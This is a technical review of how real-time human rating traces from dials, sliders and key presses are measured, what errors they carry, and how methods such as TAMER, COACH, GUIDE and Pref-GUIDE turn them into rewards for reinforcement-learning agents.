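A dial may stay high for a minute after a candidate makes one good joke because nobody has turned it back, whereas buttons record a brief burst of approval. *Assessing reception and individual responses to media messages* (Maier, 2013) describes a comparison of the two devices in a debate before the 2002 German federal election. Their average traces correlated at 0.39 over the whole debate and at up to 0.69 around its key moments. With both devices, supporters rated their own candidate higher, and the ratings matched viewers' later opinions about who had won.

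Two devices of the same kind agree better. Waldvogel and colleagues cite a comparison in which one randomly chosen group used an on-screen slider and another used a physical dial, and the groups' average traces correlated at 0.77. *Breaking Out of the Lab* compared dials in a laboratory with a dial on a smartphone app during a 2013 debate. Waldvogel and colleagues report correlations above 0.51 for that study, but its groups were not random and watched in different places.

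Maier also reports that rating made a heated debate harder to remember, whether viewers used dials or buttons. Rating did not have this effect when the candidates spoke without interrupting each other.

#### Picking out single moments

Reliability matters most when researchers want to know the effect of a single remark. In a 2005 debate, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder declared his love for his wife, and many commentators thought this had impressed viewers. According to Maier, the real-time ratings showed no particular response.

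Finding important moments in the curve itself is riskier. Lawson and colleagues describe a common procedure in which researchers look for peaks and drops in the average trace, then test whether ratings just before and after them differ significantly. If a video contains 60 moments at which nothing important happens, a test at the 5% level will still flag about three of them, and a researcher who picks the largest jumps will probably test those. Researchers could avoid this by using one half of the audience to find the moments and the other half to test them.

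### What averaging can and cannot remove

The rating that person i gives at time t can be written as

d_i(t) = e(t) + b(t) + u_i(t),

where e(t) is the evaluation the raters have in common, b(t) is an error they all share, and u_i(t) is that person's own error. If the individual errors are independent, averaging n raters divides their standard deviation by √n. The shared error stays the same. Suppose individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and the shared error one of 5. The total error is then √(25 + 400/10), or 8.1 points, with ten raters and 5.4 points with a hundred. No number of raters will bring it below 5.

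The errors that raters share include the average response lag, the overshooting on the green screen, the tendency to lower a rating faster than to raise it, and the pull of a common starting position. Differences in lag between raters blur the average instead. A shared error appears in both halves of an audience and makes them agree more, so measures of agreement can't detect it. Individual errors can also become shared. Dial studies often seat up to 25 people in one room, where a loud laugh may lead everyone to turn their dials.

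People who have stopped rating also distort the average. Lawson and colleagues warn that a dial keeps sending its position while it is switched on, even if nobody is holding it. If three of 30 dials lie unused at 50, every swing in the average shrinks by a tenth.

An average rating can also match no individual rater's opinion. If 60 supporters of a candidate rate an attack on the candidate's rival at +1 and 40 people who oppose the candidate rate it at −1, the average is +0.2, a mild approval that none of them felt. With the group sizes reversed, it would be −0.2. In the German state debates, a program using only the ratings correctly identified which of the two main parties a viewer supported in 79% to 89% of cases. In North Rhine-Westphalia, 55% of the viewers supported one candidate's party and 16% the other's, so the average mainly reflected one side. Plotting a separate curve for each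 group avoids this problem, provided the researcher knows which groups matter.

When researchers don't know which groups the raters belong to, they sometimes infer the groups from the traces. In the film study, Booth and Narayanan used a program to divide the ten raters of each clip into two clusters and kept the cluster with higher internal agreement, even if it was smaller. For one clip of the comedy *The Hustle*, this left three people. The other seven may have been careless, or they may have had a different idea of what counts as violence. Agreement scores can't distinguish the two, but a green-screen test could help. Someone who follows the screen accurately and still disagrees about the film is more likely to have a different opinion than to be careless.

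## Using a rating trace directly as an agent's reward

Suppose a robot arm slides a glass aside to reach the plate behind it, and a rater turns the dial to +3. The rater may mean that moving the glass was worth 3 points in itself, that it was a good move considering what the arm can do next, or that it was better than what the arm usually does. Reinforcement learning has a different quantity for each of these. For an action a in a situation s, they are:

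- r(s, a), the immediate reward, which covers this step only
- Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes this action and then carries on as usual
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage, where V(s) is the return the agent can expect if it behaves as usual at this step too.

A program should add up immediate rewards, but not values of Q, because each Q value already includes future rewards. If clearing a plate is worth 10 points and takes three good moves, a rater who thinks about consequences may give each move a 10, for a total of 30. A roundabout route of six moves to the same plate would get 60, so an agent that maximizes the sum learns to take longer routes. If the agent instead treats the ratings as values of Q and always picks the action with the highest expected rating, it gains nothing from extra steps.

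### Judging an action by its consequences

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) built a method called TAMER on this interpretation. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program learns to predict the feedback for each possible action and takes the action with the highest prediction, without adding up the feedback it expects later. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered the long-term effects, so the program only has to work out which of the last few actions the trainer was responding to.

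Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 66 lines by the third game. In Knox and Stone's comparison, the programs that learned from the game's score had cleared five lines or fewer by then, but the best of them reached hundreds of thousands after thousands of games. The agents trained with human feedback improved faster at first but peaked much lower, and most trainers stopped by the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further.

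TAMER does not learn from time steps without a key press, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left. A dial still outputs a value when nobody is holding it, so an agent may learn from a rating that nobody is giving.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tested what happens when a program does add up the feedback. They varied the discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward k steps in the future by γᵏ. With γ = 0 the agent considers only the current step, as in TAMER, and with γ = 1 it values all future rewards equally. Online participants used two keys, worth +1 and −1, to teach a simulated robot to find water in a 30-square maze. The robots did worse as γ rose. They were significantly more likely to reach the water all five times with γ = 0 than with γ = 0.9 or 1, although each setting had only seven to ten trainers.

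This happened because people praise more than they punish. In two earlier sets of training sessions, 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than punishment, including some whose Tetris agents could hardly clear a line. Reaching the water ends the episode and the praise, so a robot that gets mostly praise while walking in a circle can earn more by circling forever. With γ = 0.99, a circle that earns an average of 0.5 a step is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99), or 50 points, which may be more than any route to the water. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem, and 87% of the trainers in the maze experiment created at least one such circuit.

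They removed the incentive by sending the robot back to the start when it reached the water and treating the whole session as one continuous task, so reaching the water no longer stopped the rewards. Performance was then generally good at every γ below 1. Agents that looked far ahead also seemed to learn where the water was, as well as which moves the trainer liked, so they coped better with changes to the maze.

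### Comparing an action with usual behaviour

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, they rated the dog on a slider that ran from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward) and started in the middle each time. The dog's first two runs were both bad (straight across the green), both alright (a detour around it) or both good (the shortest permitted route). Its third run was always alright. The table shows how people rated the first step of that third run.

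| First two runs | Average rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised or punished the same step depending on what the dog had done before. The slider's previous position can't explain this, because the slider returned to the middle before each rating.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles the advantage, but the match is rough. After two alright runs, a third is usual behaviour, so its advantage should be about zero, yet people rated it −18. They may also have been punishing the dog for failing to improve.

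If feedback is an advantage, praise for a good action should fade as the action becomes a habit. A program that treats praise as a fixed value will then lower its estimate of the action's value. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a wheeled robot running a version of TAMER. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward because the single reward had lowered the predicted value of staying still.

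Their own method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), changes the policy directly. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable settings, π(a|s) for the probability of choosing action a in situation s, and f for the feedback, the change is

Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a|s),

where α sets the size of the change. Positive feedback always makes the action more likely, even when it is weaker than before. COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. One of the researchers did the training, so this shows what the method can do with an expert.

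Adding up advantages is less harmful than adding up values of Q. The advantage is zero by definition when averaged over an agent's usual choices, so future ratings add nothing on average. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this fact to prove that a version of COACH settles on a policy when the feedback is an advantage. But the ratings must describe the agent's current behaviour. A +3 from the first minute of training is out of date once the arm makes that move every time. A program that stores and reuses old ratings therefore mixes judgements made by different standards.

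### Earlier ways of handling the delay

In Mountain Car, a game in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to rate a single action. TAMER therefore divided the rating from each key press among the actions of the previous 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, widened this window to between 0.2 and 4 seconds. For feedback at time t_f, an action that lasted from t_s to t_e gets the weight

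w = ∫ p(x) dx, from x = t_f − t_e to x = t_f − t_s,

where p(x) is the assumed probability density of a delay of x seconds. Warnell and colleagues made every delay in the window equally likely. With half-second actions, a press then affects eight of them. The latest gets 0.3/3.8, or 8% of the weight, and each of the other seven gets 13%. The program learns to predict the same feedback for all eight, so one bad move casts blame on seven others. Only further presses, with other combinations of actions in the window, can clear them. This was still good enough for a bowling game, where 15 minutes of feedback produced agents that often beat their own trainers.

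COACH assigned feedback to the action taken 0.198 seconds earlier. A later version, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), used a delay of just over one second, because that worked for its task and trainers.

*Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) again used a 0.2-second correction, this time in CerealBar, a game in which a person types instructions for an agent to carry out. The person can press a positive or negative button at any time. The program moves each press 0.2 seconds earlier, adds up the presses between one action and the next, and keeps only the sign of the total. This gave a reward to 63% of actions. People often wait to see where the agent is going, so Suhr and Artzi then gave each action without a reward the next available one, if it came within eight actions. That raised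 the share to 82%, while the proportion of wrong rewards stayed at about 7%. As in TAMER, training used only the reward for the current action. Over 11 rounds of play and retraining, the share of instructions that the agent carried out correctly rose by 15.4 percentage points.

These delays are much shorter than the three or four seconds that people took to rate emotions on video. Pressing a button when an agent turns the wrong way requires less judgement, and the person doesn't have to move a control to a new level. A delay measured in one task therefore doesn't reliably predict the delay in another.

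Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning based Embodied Agents Modelling Human Users*, varied how long a piece of feedback keeps its effect. A simulated robot learned to copy the movement of its left arm with its right, using both a programmed reward and feedback from a simulated rater. The average error was 0.22 without the rater's feedback, 0.12 with the best combination of settings and 0.38 with the worst. Chance probably explains part of the difference, because the rater was right only 60% of the time in the best combination and 90% in the worst, and the worst had just four runs. The simulation didn't vary how late the rater responded.

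### GUIDE

In Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, 50 adults with no training in the tasks or the algorithm rated agents by hovering a mouse over a scale. The position of the mouse gave a rating f_t for every step, and the program added it to the reward from the game:

r_t = f_t + r_t(game).

DDPG, a standard algorithm, then learned from the sum, with γ = 0.99. This treats the rating as an immediate reward, although the raters had only been asked to assess the agent's performance and could have meant any of the three quantities.

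The agent played three games. In Bowling, it earned a point for each pin. In Find Treasure, it explored a maze it could only partly see, and earned 10 points for reaching the treasure but lost 1 for every step. Episodes lasted at most 15 seconds. Hide-and-Seek had the same rewards, but the agent had to catch an opponent that ran away.

People rated the agent for ten minutes while a second neural network learned to predict their ratings from the agent's situation and action. For the next ten minutes, the network's predictions replaced the human ratings. If raters' standards rise as an agent improves, the network is always somewhat out of date, because it learns from ratings of earlier, weaker play.

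Zhang and colleagues tried the games themselves and judged that ratings matched the intended actions best when moved 2 seconds earlier in Bowling and 1 second earlier in the two maze games. They used these shifts for every rater. But they found that people with faster reflexes trained better Hide-and-Seek agents, and suggested that faster raters' feedback fell closer to the actions they meant to rate. If so, setting a separate shift for each rater should help.

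In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the maze games, GUIDE agents succeeded up to 30% more often than DDPG agents that learned from the game alone, and matched the DDPG agents' level in half the time. They did up to 50% better than agents trained with a modernized Deep TAMER. These figures are for the 15 raters with the highest scores on six cognitive tests. GUIDE's average over all 50 raters was lower but still well above both alternatives, and up to 40 percentage points above Deep TAMER's.

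The comparison with DDPG is fairer than the one with Deep TAMER, because the ratings are the main difference. The Deep TAMER agents received no reward from the game, and in the maze games their program assigned each rating to actions taken between 0.2 and 1 second earlier. If the usual delay was about 1 second, as the shift assumes, most of those actions came too late to have caused the rating.

Zhang and colleagues also trained agents in the maze games with an engineered reward that had no noise or delay. It rewarded exploring until the target came into view and approaching it after that. Agents trained by the 15 top-scoring raters performed nearly as well. The researchers call the engineered reward's results an upper bound, though not a strict one, since a perceptive rater could give better guidance than the formula. The gap between the two doesn't measure the harm done by delay and noise,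 because people may have rewarded different things than the formula did. Adding delay or noise to the engineered reward would measure that harm directly.

Two 2025 papers avoid using raw ratings directly as reward. In *CueLearner* (2025), the trainer indicates how an action should change instead of scoring it. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji, 2025) describes real-time ratings as noisy and inconsistent, and converts them into comparisons for training.

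### A two-second delay in a fifteen-second episode

Suppose an agent explores a maze in 30 half-second steps. A rater judges every step correctly but responds 2 seconds, or four steps, late. The rater's mouse starts at zero.

| Steps | What the agent does | Rating each step deserves | Rating the computer stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Walks along a corridor | 0 | 0 |
| 10–13 | Enters a dead end | −1 | 0 |
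| 14–17 | Backs out | +1 | −1 |
| 18–21 | Walks along a corridor | 0 | +1 |
| 22–26 | Walks along a corridor | 0 | 0 |
| 27–30 | Approaches the treasure | +1 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 0 |

A program that looks only at the current step learns that entering a dead end is harmless and backing out of it is bad. A reward model trained to predict the stored ratings learns the same error, and so does any agent trained with that model.

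A program that adds up later rewards handles the delay better, because the penalty still comes after the decision to enter the dead end. By the time the agent backs out, it will receive the rater's four delayed −1s whatever it does, so they don't make backing out look worse than the alternatives. But algorithms such as DDPG predict future rewards from the agent's current situation, and the same square of corridor is followed by penalties when the agent has just entered a dead end but not otherwise. Unless the description of the situation includes the last four steps, the program can't distinguish the two cases, and the ratings look random.

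Discounting hardly matters here. With γ = 0.99, a delay of four steps reduces the weight of each rating by about 4%.

The total falls from 4 to 0 because the last four ratings arrive after the episode has ended. These are 13% of the ratings in a full episode, but 40% if the agent finds the treasure in 5 seconds. The lost share grows as the agent improves, and the lost ratings include the praise for reaching the goal. If the next episode starts immediately, that praise is credited to the new episode's first four steps instead. In GUIDE, the 10 points for the treasure came from the game without delay, which probably reduced the harm to training.

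Moving the ratings four steps earlier corrects every row of the table, as long as the computer keeps recording for 2 seconds after the episode ends. But one person's lag can vary by almost 2 seconds between events, so a fixed shift will put many ratings several steps away from the right action. This matters little if successive steps deserve similar ratings. If the correlation between neighbouring steps is 0.9 and shrinks by the same factor with each further step, steps four apart still correlate at 0.9⁴, or 0.66. If neighbouring steps correlate at 0.5, steps four apart correlate at only 0.06, and a rating misplaced by that much is almost useless for judging the right action.

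### Ratings that are always too high

If every rating is c points too high, an episode of T steps gains c · T points. This is harmless when all episodes have the same length. Otherwise a positive c favours long episodes, as with the unadjusted 1-to-9 dial, and a negative c favours short ones.

Find Treasure shows how large the error has to be. Suppose the agent can reach the treasure in 10 steps or wander for the full 30, and receives an average rating of c either way. Ignoring discounting, the totals are

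10 − 10 + 10c = 10c for finding the treasure, and

−30 + 30c for wandering.

Finding the treasure is better as long as c is below 1.5. The game's own rewards therefore keep moderately generous ratings from making it better to avoid the treasure. This may be why GUIDE worked with γ = 0.99 in episodes that ended at a goal, a combination that failed in Knox and Stone's maze, where ratings were the only reward.

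A constant error does no harm in TAMER, because it raises the predictions for all actions equally. It does no harm in COACH either, if each rating affects only the action it is about. Otherwise, a researcher can give every episode the same length or treat the session as one continuous task, as Knox and Stone did. Subtracting each rater's average is riskier. If a rater gives one agent a steady 8 and another a steady 2, subtracting the average separately for each agent leaves both with a reward of zero.

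### Ratings that fall faster than they rise

When ratings fall quickly and recover slowly, adding up the rewards doesn't correct the error, because the total is too low. In the earlier example, behaviour that deserved an average of 0 got an average of about −0.28, so an agent would learn to prefer behaviour that deserves a steady −0.2.

The error also discourages exploration. A learning agent has to try actions whose results it can't predict, and the resulting mix of good and bad steps is penalized, while an agent that repeats one mediocre routine avoids the penalty. Subtracting a constant from every rating doesn't change this.

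### Rewarding changes in the dial

A program can reward the change in the dial at each step instead of its level. These rewards are a poor goal on their own because they cancel out over an episode, as in the example of the patient's pain. But the cancelling is useful when the agent has another reward that defines success.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied extra rewards that guide an agent towards a goal. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show how such rewards can keep an agent from its goal. In his example, a bicycle loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching a goal on the right. To speed up learning, a programmer adds 3 points for every move to the right. The bicycle now earns 2 points when it moves right and loses 1 when it moves left, so it gains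 a point each time it goes right and back again, and it does better by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a real case in which a simulated bicycle rode in circles because its programmers rewarded it for approaching the goal but did not punish it for moving away. A rater who praises progress but overlooks retreats creates the same incentive.

Ng and colleagues give each situation a number, called its potential Φ, and add the reward

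F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

when the agent moves from situation s to s′. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each move to the right and γ = 1, a move right earns 2 and a move left costs 4. Going back and forth now loses 2 points. More generally, adding F changes the best achievable return from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the best action remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the original one, can change the best policy in some task.

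Using the dial reading d as the potential gives an added reward of γd_t − d_{t−1}. The discounted sum over an episode is

γᵀd_T − d_0.

If the program treats the end of every episode as a return to neutral, d_T is zero and only the starting reading is left in the sum. The agent can't change that reading, so the added reward can't make a worse policy look better. This holds even if the rater is late, slow to forgive or plainly wrong, because every reading in between is added once and subtracted once. Bad ratings can still slow down learning.

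Without the γ in the formula, an agent can gain reward by repeatedly making the dial rise and fall. Suppose the program rewards d_t − d_{t−1} while discounting by 0.99 a step. If the agent makes the dial rise by 8 points and then fall by 8 ten steps later, it gains 8 − 8 · 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.8 points.

Zhang and colleagues describe GUIDE as a form of reward shaping and cite the 1999 paper, but the guarantee doesn't apply because GUIDE adds the level of each rating to the game's reward, not the change in rating. Using changes would keep bad ratings from altering the game's goal, but it would also prevent raters from teaching the agent anything that the game doesn't reward, such as moving gently. A table-clearing arm that has no other reward has to learn from the levels, even though they contain errors.

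### Agents trained on people's feelings

Some researchers have trained agents on people's ratings of their own feelings rather than ratings of the agent's behavior. *Go-Blend behavior and affect* (2021) rewarded a game-playing agent for reproducing the arousal that people had reported in traces. Adding this to a reward for playing well lowered the agent's performance slightly, though it remained competitive with human players. But all the agents, including one that acted at random, quickly collected a high arousal reward. A reward this easy to get gives an agent little guidance, even if the traces are accurate.

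In *Play with Emotion* (Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues, 2022), agents played a racing game, and their patterns of driving and arousal varied with the arousal reward. The researchers also used arousal to choose which earlier points in the game an agent would return to and explore from, and this produced agents that played better. A wrong arousal value does less damage when used to choose these points than when used as a reward, because it wastes some exploration but doesn't change the agent's goal.

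A trainer's face can supply feedback without a dial. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) had 561 museum visitors train a Mario-playing agent with key presses while a camera recorded their faces. A neural network learned to predict the key presses from the faces, and in a simulation an agent could learn from these predictions alone. The predictions were more accurate for people who had been told that their expressions would help train the agent, because these people exaggerated their expressions.

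Li and colleagues also describe robots that learn from the feelings of the people they serve. One robot tutored 34 preschool children over two months, and its reward combined how pleased and how engaged each child's face appeared. Such a reward could favour easy, amusing lessons over useful ones, much as audience ratings once nearly led to a good teacher losing his job.

Another robot, which kept children company while they played chess, chose among several ways of showing empathy. Its reward was the change in the child's valence from before each response to after it. The program rewarded each response separately rather than adding up the changes over the whole game, so an improvement still counted if the child's valence later fell.

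## Converting traces into comparisons and pooling raters

A program can learn from the order of nearby ratings in a trace instead of using the numbers as rewards. The order doesn't depend on how generous the rater is, and it gives the program comparisons such as "this step was better than that one". Ji and Boyuan Chen, who had both worked on GUIDE, built Pref-GUIDE on this idea. They reused the ratings that 50 people had given GUIDE's agents and recruited no new raters. Each person had rated for five minutes in Bowling and ten minutes in each of the two maze games, Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek.

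Pref-GUIDE differs from GUIDE only after the rater leaves, when a reward model replaces the rater. It trains this model to predict which of two moments the person rated higher, whereas GUIDE's model predicted the ratings themselves.

### From ten ratings to 45 pairs

Each rating belongs to a short clip, which consists of three consecutive images and the agent's actions. The program converts the ratings in four steps:

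1. Take ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds.
2. Form every possible pair, which gives 10 · 9/2 = 45 pairs.
3. Label each pair 1 if the first clip has the higher rating and 0 if the second does. If the ratings differ by less than 5% of the range (0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1), label the pair 0.5, a tie.
4. Move the window forward by one rating and repeat.

Here is an invented window from Find Treasure:

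| Steps | What the agent does | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Walks along a corridor | 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 |
| 4 | Sees the treasure and turns towards it | 0.40 |
| 5–7 | Approaches the treasure | 0.60, 0.62, 0.60 |
| 8 | Turns away | 0.28 |
| 9–10 | Walks back | −0.10, −0.15 |

Seven of the 45 pairs are ties: three among the corridor steps, three among the approaching steps, and one between the last two steps. The other 38 are preferences, such as step 5 over step 8 and step 8 over step 3.

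If the rater gets stricter over the next five minutes and then rates the same ten steps 0.5 lower, all 45 labels stay the same. The drift within a single window is less than 0.01, far below the margin for a tie. But the drift is a problem for a model that predicts the ratings themselves, because approaching the treasure now earns 0.10, less than turning away from it earned earlier (0.28).

The conversion produces many more training examples but no new information. Ten minutes at two ratings a second give 1,200 numbers. The program turns these into 53,595 labelled pairs, but only 10,755 are distinct because the windows overlap. Two neighbouring steps appear together in nine windows, while two steps 4.5 seconds apart share only one. The steps in a labelled pair are therefore 1.8 seconds apart on average.

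### The reward model

The reward model is a neural network that gives each clip a number, r. Ji and Chen train it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If r(A) is 1 and r(B) is 0, the probability is 0.73. Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity, added up over all pairs, as small as possible:

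−[y · log P(A beats B) + (1 − y) · log P(B beats A)],

where y is the label. A label of 1 pushes r(A) further above r(B), and a label of 0.5 pulls the two together.

Only differences between rewards affect these probabilities, so adding 5 to every reward leaves them unchanged. The conversion therefore removes the rater's zero point without supplying another, and if the zero point is wrong, the agent can still collect more reward by making episodes last longer.

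The labels also discard the size of each difference. Preferring a clip rated 0.28 to one rated 0.15 produces the same label as preferring a clip rated 0.62 to one rated −0.15. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that graded comparisons have worked better than plain choices between two clips. A trace already contains such grades, so a program could give larger differences more weight.

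### Why the same behaviour gets different ratings

Ji and Chen chose short windows because raters seemed to contradict themselves over longer periods. They used an image-recognition network called DINO to describe each clip as a list of numbers, then used a method called t-SNE to turn these lists into a two-dimensional map with similar clips close together. For most of the 50 raters, a clip's position on the map had no clear relation to the rating they gave it. For one rater, Ji and Chen also picked eight clips from each game and matched each with the nearest clip on the map that was at least 100 steps away in time. Clips that looked almost identical had received very different ratings.

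Ji and Chen attribute the change in ratings to people's standards shifting as the agent improves. Early in training, a rater rewards the agent for exploring at all. Later, the rater expects it to head for the target and penalizes the same wandering. The virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues fits this account, since people's ratings of a step depended on what the dog had done before. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites that work for the view that trainers tend to reward improvement over the learner's current competence. If Ji and Chen are right, the change in ratings isn't a mistake, and short windows help because an agent's competence hardly changes in five seconds.

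The maps don't show when the rater gave each rating, however, so they can't show standards moving in one direction. Several other things could produce the same scatter:

- **Lag.** A rating that arrives a second later than the program assumes belongs to a different clip.
- **Inattention.** If the rater stops paying attention, the mouse keeps supplying the last rating.
- **Missing context.** Three images leave out most of what came before. Walking down a corridor is sensible the first time and a waste of time the second.
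- **The map itself.** Clips that look alike to DINO and t-SNE may deserve different rewards.

Some evidence supports the last of these. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) grouped the behaviour of simulated agents in ten test cases. Groups drawn from a t-SNE map mixed good and bad behaviour significantly more than groups that a program formed directly from the movements.

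Ji and Chen could test their explanation on their existing ratings by plotting the rating difference between similar clips against the time between them. If standards rise, the difference should grow with time, and the later clip should usually get the lower rating. Random lapses of attention should cause about as large a difference after one minute as after eight.

People's preferences can drift as well. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trained models on people's earlier answers and tested them on later ones. For some participants, the models got worse over time in three of four settings. Pref-GUIDE limits this problem by never comparing moments more than 4.5 seconds apart.

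### Fifty reward models vote

The method described so far, Pref-GUIDE Individual, trains a separate reward model for each rater, so one careless rater can spoil an agent's training. Pref-GUIDE Voting pools the raters. It runs all 50 reward models on each pair of clips and records 1 for each model that gives the first clip a higher reward, 0 for each that gives the second a higher reward, and 0.5 for each tie. The average becomes the pair's label for training one final reward model.

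Suppose 31 models score clip A higher, 9 score clip B higher and 10 rate them equally. Counting each tie as half, the label is (31 + 5)/50, or 0.72. The Bradley–Terry formula fits this label best when r(A) − r(B) is log(0.72/0.28), or 0.94. If all 50 models score A higher, the label is 1, and training keeps widening the gap however small the difference in quality. The size of the reward therefore depends on how many models agree, so a slight improvement that every rater notices can earn the agent more reward than a large one that raters disagree about.

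Ji and Chen's algorithm uses the same tie margin for predicted rewards as for the original ratings, but Bradley–Terry rewards have no fixed scale. A model whose predictions are close together will produce more ties than one whose predictions are spread out, even if both rank the clips in the same order.

In examples from Find Treasure, the votes favoured an agent that explored over one that stalled near the start, and an agent that moved towards the treasure over one that moved away. The votes were about even for two equally exploratory clips. These results are sensible, though Ji and Chen show only four pairs.

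### What the experiments found

After their raters left, the agents trained for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the maze games. With the 15 raters who had scored best on cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE Individual clearly beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 raters, it fell slightly below GUIDE in Find Treasure. Voting did best with both groups of raters. In both maze games, it also beat the engineered reward that Zhang and colleagues had described as an upper bound. So pooled ratings can beat one sensible reward formula, though a better formula might still outperform them.

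Voting draws on 50 people's ratings and each GUIDE agent on only one person's, which gives voting an advantage unrelated to comparisons. A more informative test, which Ji and Chen don't report, would put the 50 GUIDE models on a common scale and average their predictions. If that did as well as voting, the improvement over individual GUIDE agents would be due to pooling.

They did test the parts of their own method, using the 15 top-scoring raters:

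| Change to the method | Effect |
|---|---|
| Take pairs from the whole session instead of short windows | Worse |
| Treat every difference as a preference, however small | Worse |
| Label each pair by simple majority instead of by the share of votes | Worse |
| Train one model on everyone's data instead of voting | Better in Bowling, worse in both maze games |

The first result is consistent with raters shifting their standards, but also with raters not paying attention. If a rater leaves the mouse high for one minute and low for the next, comparisons across the whole session will be misleading. Comparisons within short windows will mostly avoid this problem, because few of those windows include the change.

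Ji and Chen attribute the single model's poor maze results to conflicts between raters. They don't explain why it won in Bowling, but each person rated Bowling for only half as long, so the individual models may have had too little data to vote well.

With voting, the agents did about as well with ratings from the top 15 raters as with ratings from all 50. Ji and Chen think that voting dilutes the noise from less consistent people. But the 15 raters with the lowest test scores, 30% of the group, supplied between 29% and 30% of the winning votes. If their models had been much noisier than the others, their votes should have won less often. Their models may have been about as good as everyone else's, or all the models may have been similarly noisy.

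Ji and Chen published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. As of December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the results or tested the method outside these three games. All the evidence therefore comes from one set of ratings, and the raters never watched an agent trained with Pref-GUIDE.

### Delay survives the conversion

Every rating in a window is late by about the same amount, so comparing the ratings with each other doesn't remove the delay. Suppose one rater in Find Treasure responds a second later than GUIDE's fixed shift allows for, and had the mouse at 0.10 before the window in the table above began. For the ten steps, the computer then stores

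0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.40, 0.60, 0.62, 0.60, 0.28.

Of the 38 preferences in the original window, 14 are unchanged, 14 are reversed and 10 have become ties. Four of the seven original ties have become preferences. For example, the reward model learns that walking away from the treasure (step 9) is better than approaching it (step 5).

Short windows may make a model more sensitive to delay, because they keep the fast changes in the trace and discard the slow ones, which a delay hardly affects. A longer window would include more of the slow changes, but also more drift.

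The conversion also doesn't correct for ratings that fall faster than they rise. For example, suppose an agent deserves a steady +1 except for a one-second mistake that deserves −1, and the rater has the time constants used earlier, 1 second for falling and 4 seconds for rising. The rating drops to 0.21 half a second into the mistake, and two seconds after the mistake ends it has climbed back only to 0.23. The program labels these two moments a tie, although one is a mistake and the other is good behaviour. It also ranks the good behaviour after the mistake below identical behaviour before it.

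Comparing clips within a window loses information when behaviour is steady. If an agent stands in a corner for a minute and the rater holds the mouse at −0.8, every pair within that minute is a tie. A minute of excellent play at a steady +0.8 gives only ties too. The labels show which behaviour is better only where a window includes a change from one to the other, or where similar clips elsewhere link the two. A rater who has stopped paying attention also produces only ties, which teach the model that everything the agent did in that time was equally good.

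Ji and Chen suggest a warm-up session to find the best window length and tie margin for each person. The same session could include events with known times, as in the laughter study, to measure each person's lag before the program forms any pairs.

### Ranking curves that people draw on recordings

Six years earlier, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind had turned traces into rankings on real robots in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019). People drew a curve between 0 and 1 to show how close a robot arm was to completing its task. They moved back and forth through a recording as they drew, so their reaction time mattered little. One person could label hundreds of frames a minute.

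Annotators largely agreed about which moments in an episode were better, but they used the scale differently. Cabi and colleagues therefore compared frames only within an episode. If the curve was more than 0.2 higher at frame q than at frame t, the reward model paid a penalty of

max(0, r(t) − r(q) + 0.1),

which disappears once r(q) is at least 0.1 above r(t). A second rule concerned success. Frames that people had drawn above 0.85 had to get a predicted reward of at least 0.9, and all others had to stay at or below 0.7. This rule gives every episode a common reference point, which Pref-GUIDE lacks.

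Robots trained this way lifted a green block in 80% of trials and stacked it on a red one in 60%. With green objects they had never seen, the rates were 50% and 40%. Cabi and colleagues varied the training data and the learning algorithm but not the ranking rule, so their results don't show how much the ranking contributed.

Early reward models often gave high rewards to unwanted behaviour, and the policies exploited this. People then drew curves for those episodes and retrained the model, usually two or three times per task. In Pref-GUIDE the rater has already left, so nobody can correct these errors.

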